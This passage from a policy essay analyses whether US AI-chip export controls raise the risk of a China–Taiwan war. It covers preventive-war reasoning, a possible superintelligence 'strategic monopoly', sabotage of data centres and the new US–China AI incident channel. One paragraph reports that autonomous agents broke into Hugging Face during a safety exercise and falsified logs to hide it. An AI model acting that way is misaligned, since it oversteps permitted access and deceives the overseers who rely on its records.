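The controls may also strengthen China's political motives for using force. ODNI says that China threatens force partly to counter what it sees as an American attempt to use Taiwan against China's rise. Taiwan is now preparing to play a larger part in the cutoff. Its economy minister said in October that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods and make it a crime to ship them to China without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. He linked the plan to commitments in a trade deal with the United States. Chinese leaders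 could take this as further proof that Washington is using the island against them, though they had reached that conclusion long before the chip controls.

### What four years of peace show

China has not invaded Taiwan in the four years since October 2022. This is evidence against the idea that the controls would quickly provoke a war, as the oil embargo helped to do in 1941. It is much weaker evidence that the controls have not increased the risk of one.

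Suppose that the chance of an invasion would be 1 percent a year without the controls, and that we cannot decide whether they have left it there or tripled it to 3 percent. The chance of four peaceful years is

0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 if the controls made no difference, and 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89 if they tripled the risk

If we began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, four years of peace should lower the probability we give the tripled risk only from 50 percent to 48. If the alternative had been a risk of 30 percent a year, its probability would have fallen to 20 percent.

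There are other reasons not to conclude too much from the peace so far. China's armed forces may not have been ready to invade, so we can't infer much from their restraint about what its leaders wanted to do. The cutoff was also incomplete, since Chinese companies could smuggle chips and, until the rule of November 2026, rent them abroad. If that rule holds, the next few years will be a harder test of whether the controls provoke a war than the last four were.

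Armed escalation could also fall short of an invasion. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, criticises the American assessment for considering little besides invasion. In the summer of 2026 China sent dozens of coast guard ships to waters east of Taiwan to assert its authority there. A commission that advises the US Congress on China warned in November that the risk of a quarantine or blockade was growing, as UDN's *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月* (2026) reports. But the commission's explanation is political, as it expects Xi to have a stronger military by 2028 and less confidence that milder pressure will bring unification.

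### Signs to watch

Some events would make war more likely but would not be evidence about the effect of the controls. American officials worry most about a victory for Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party in 2028, especially if President Lai Ching-te wins again. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that the party made large gains in local elections in November 2026 but failed to unseat opposition mayors in key cities. The results therefore give Beijing no clear forecast for 2028. Asia Society's *The Stakes* considers two more extreme possibilities, a formal declaration of independence by Taiwan and American recognition of it as a state. War would also become more likely if China's military command recovered from the purges.

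Other evidence would be needed to show that restricting chips makes a war more likely. If Chinese leaders or authoritative military writers began to describe access to chips as a reason to use force, that would be much stronger evidence than a remark by an economist. Another bad sign would be China urgently seeking Nvidia's chips, after turning them away, while its own factories missed their targets. Plans or exercises for a blockade that singled out chip shipments would suggest that China wanted to deny Taiwan's chips to the United States, a motive that should weaken as TSMC's American plants become independent.

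The United States could create the conditions that Copeland feared by extending its cutoff of AI chips to the ordinary chips that China buys from Taiwan. That would affect far more of China's economy and could convince its leaders that they had no future access to chips left to protect. An agreement on which chips China may buy would be the best evidence that the danger was receding, if its terms survived a change of president.

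## Does the prospect of superhuman AI raise the danger?

A war over chips is more plausible if AI is about to give one country a permanent military advantage. A government that expects to fall behind in an ordinary industry can plan to catch up later, but it may think it won't get that chance if it expects its rival to become able to disarm it. This fear is mainly about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, which no laboratory has built yet. The fear makes the chip controls more dangerous only if Chinese leaders share it and think an attack would help.

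### A lead that could become permanent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage that a country might get from AI. At the lower level, the country could overpower its rivals with cyberattacks or drones, but the rivals would still have their nuclear weapons. At the higher level, which the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", it could defeat those weapons too, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down any missiles that survived a first strike. China has nuclear weapons, so only a strategic monopoly would leave it defenceless.

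This advantage could come quickly if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade's work would take a year.

Suppose American laboratories reach this point six months before Chinese ones. By the time the Chinese laboratories get there, the Americans will have made progress that would once have taken five years. If a shortage of chips stretches the lag to nine months, the gap grows to seven and a half years. A cutoff that would ordinarily set China back three months would then set it back two and a half years.

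The calculation assumes that nothing else slows the automated researchers down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI coding agents may already be starting such an acceleration. But they cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. A missile defence designed by a superintelligence, for example, would still have to be built in factories.

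If Chinese leaders expect the leader in AI to gain a strategic monopoly, meaning the ability to disarm everyone else, the chip controls look to them like a bid for dominance. When Jake Sullivan said in 2022 that he wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, he might have meant a head start in an important industry, but they would hear a threat. In the preventive war model, a target fights when it expects its chances of winning to fall far enough, and a rival's strategic monopoly would reduce them almost to zero.

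### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government that saw a rival nearing a strategic monopoly to sabotage the project. It would begin with spying and covert interference and, if those failed, resort to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. Each side would know this, so neither would try for a monopoly. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

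Promises of good behaviour would not remove the motive for sabotage. The leading country could use a superintelligence to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A government that trusted American intentions completely might still want to stop an American project it thought was reckless.

Hendrycks and colleagues point to two precedents from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened. The precedents show that people consider preventive attacks when they fear a rival's new weapon, and that governments can decide against them.

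A simple calculation shows what the decision might depend on. Suppose that Chinese leaders think the United States will gain a monopoly with probability *q* if nobody interferes. An attack would prevent this with probability *s* but start a nuclear war with probability *r*. If they consider a monopoly and a nuclear war equally bad, and ignore all other costs, they should attack only if

*q* > *r*/*s*

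If a missile strike had a 50 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, Chinese leaders could justify it only if they thought an American monopoly at least 40 percent likely. For a covert cyberattack with a 20 percent chance of success and a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the threshold would be 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why sabotage is a more plausible response than bombing. A chip cutoff could matter because it makes an American monopoly seem more likely to Chinese leaders if they believe that computing power will decide the contest.

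Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either government would attack. Leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see firm evidence of it. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined rival. And it is hard to imagine a government risking war with a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research. For this last point they cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack. They make an exception if the other side's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed. The United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again to avoid permanent inferiority.

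The standoff could also break down if governments could no longer see their rivals' AI projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it would be stable only while those projects were visible and open to sabotage. Laboratories would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Today's huge data centres are easy to find, but future projects might need fewer chips and be harder to find. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in such a standoff and under an American government project to dominate AI, and as medium if private companies go on developing AI much as they do now.

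#### Uncertainty about AI's military effect

James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies the preventive war argument, doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. As Rendall and colleagues report, he argues that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers think spies would steal any breakthrough before it gave its owner a lasting advantage. Leaders who accepted either argument would have much less reason to strike.

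But uncertainty could also make war more likely. Officials can count a rival's missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure what its AI can do, so two governments might each think they would win. This is Fearon's other explanation for war, in which neither side knows the other's real strength. A government that feared a rival could destroy its nuclear weapons might also be quicker to use them in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken.

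### Why the same strategists want chip controls

Hendrycks and colleagues want stricter export controls on chips, yet they also write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". A chip cutoff that worked well enough would put China at such a disadvantage.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the controls should mainly keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The threat of sabotage may restrain a superpower but is less likely to restrain terrorists, so governments have to deny terrorists the chips. Officials would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, licensing their sale and recording where each one is. Chips could also report their location and stop working if someone moved them to an unauthorized country. They hope China would guard its own chips in the same way, since, like the United States, it does not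 want terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon.

This fits the theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* as long as the controls are meant to track chips and keep them from terrorists. The theory is much harder to reconcile with holding China back, and the paper does not clearly separate the two purposes. It criticises people who would sell chips to anyone, "including adversaries", and its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends its chips on to China. The comparison with uranium doesn't justify the actual American controls, which are meant to deny computing power to China, a country that already has nuclear weapons and a large AI industry.

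Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that China need not fear an American lead in chips, because it could sabotage any attempt to turn that lead into a monopoly. China's security would then depend on its ability to wreck American data centres. The further it fell behind, the more it might worry about losing that ability, and the more reason it would have to attack early.

### Are the two governments racing?

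Rendall and colleagues argue in an October 2026 paper that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous because the United States could lose, the race could provoke a war, or people could lose control of the AI. But they are not convinced that such a race has begun.

American officials do talk about a race for superintelligence. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration has said that it seeks "global AI dominance". But the same administration has repeatedly loosened the chip controls, most notably by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A government focused only on winning such a race would be unlikely to do that.

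Rendall and colleagues find less evidence that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and say China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of China racing came almost entirely from people linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat. The story could still come true if it convinced Beijing that China had to race.

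This is reasonable evidence about China's public policy but weak evidence about what its leaders believe, since they could be running a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

China's purchases are more informative, because it gives up computing power when it turns down chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, describing a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tries to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders expected the next two or three years to decide the balance of power permanently, they should want every chip they could get. The low orders seem to be the government's choice, since Chinese companies have tried to get H200s in large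 numbers.

Chinese leaders may also expect to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe that it can (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected further American restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. State media would probably say this whatever the leaders thought in private. But if the leaders do expect to catch up, they have good reason to wait and little motive for a preventive attack.

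Xi has said more about keeping AI under control than about gaining an advantage from it. During his visit to Washington in September, he said China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. That suggests he takes the risk of losing control seriously, or at least finds it a useful subject for diplomacy. We can't infer from it whether he thinks the first country to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage.

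### Could a wide lead make the race safer?

If two countries are nearly level in the race to build superhuman AI, each has a reason to skip safety work that might make it lose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should therefore compete hard for a "healthy lead". A country two years ahead could use one of those years to make its AI safe and still finish first. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. On this view, chip controls give the leader time for safety work, and a follower with no hope of winning also has less reason to skip it.

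Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes too much about both governments. China would have to let the United States build superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing more damage than the United States could bear. The United States would have to use its lead to work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would share human goals. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

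Even if the United States spent the extra year on safety, China might not believe it. From outside, a laboratory testing its AI for safety could look much like one preparing it for military use. So although a wide lead gives the leader less reason to rush, it also gives the follower more reason for sabotage. Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day carry them out without revealing commercial or military secrets. But a government trying to keep the largest possible lead has little reason to let its rival inspect its laboratories.

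### The US–China AI dialogue

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the talks would cover the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the two leaders' agreed term for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same agreement from the Chinese side, with the next round of talks due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Bessent said in a November speech, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

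Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might think it was under attack. A quick warning from Washington through an incident channel could prevent retaliation.

Making the channel work will be harder. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents to share. Peter Richardson of Counterpoint Research points out in Arab News that it is often hard to tell quickly whether an incident was an accident, the work of a rogue group or a state attack. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident.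 In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a more general call by Xi for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two leaders also promised more cooperation on AI, though the American rule on rented chips took effect the same day.

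These contacts could help prevent a war that began with an accident or a false alarm. They do much less to ease the fear that a cutoff creates, which is about what the United States will be able to do to China in ten years. If Chinese leaders fear an American attack, knowing that a human would have to approve it will not comfort them much. Daniel Kritenbrink, a former American official quoted by Arab News, thought the September summit had done nothing to curb either side's competitive instincts on AI. McGuire thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he also sees the talks as a way to build confidence.

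Reducing that fear would probably require either limiting what the United States does with its lead or giving China some way to get chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import the best chips only if they regulated their most advanced AI and let an international agency check that they did. Belfield thinks the chip industry is concentrated enough to make this work, because many stages of production have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. Unlike a policy of denial, such an agreement would let China get chips by meeting set conditions. But China would have to trust the United States to keep supplying them, and the offer will be worth less as Huawei's chips improve.

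Trump has suggested a simpler form of relief. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, he said in a Fox News interview that week that the United States could let China buy Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200, in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. Chinese leaders might think that worth waiting for if they expected a long competition, but the offer would not reassure them at all if they expected superintelligence before the chips arrived.
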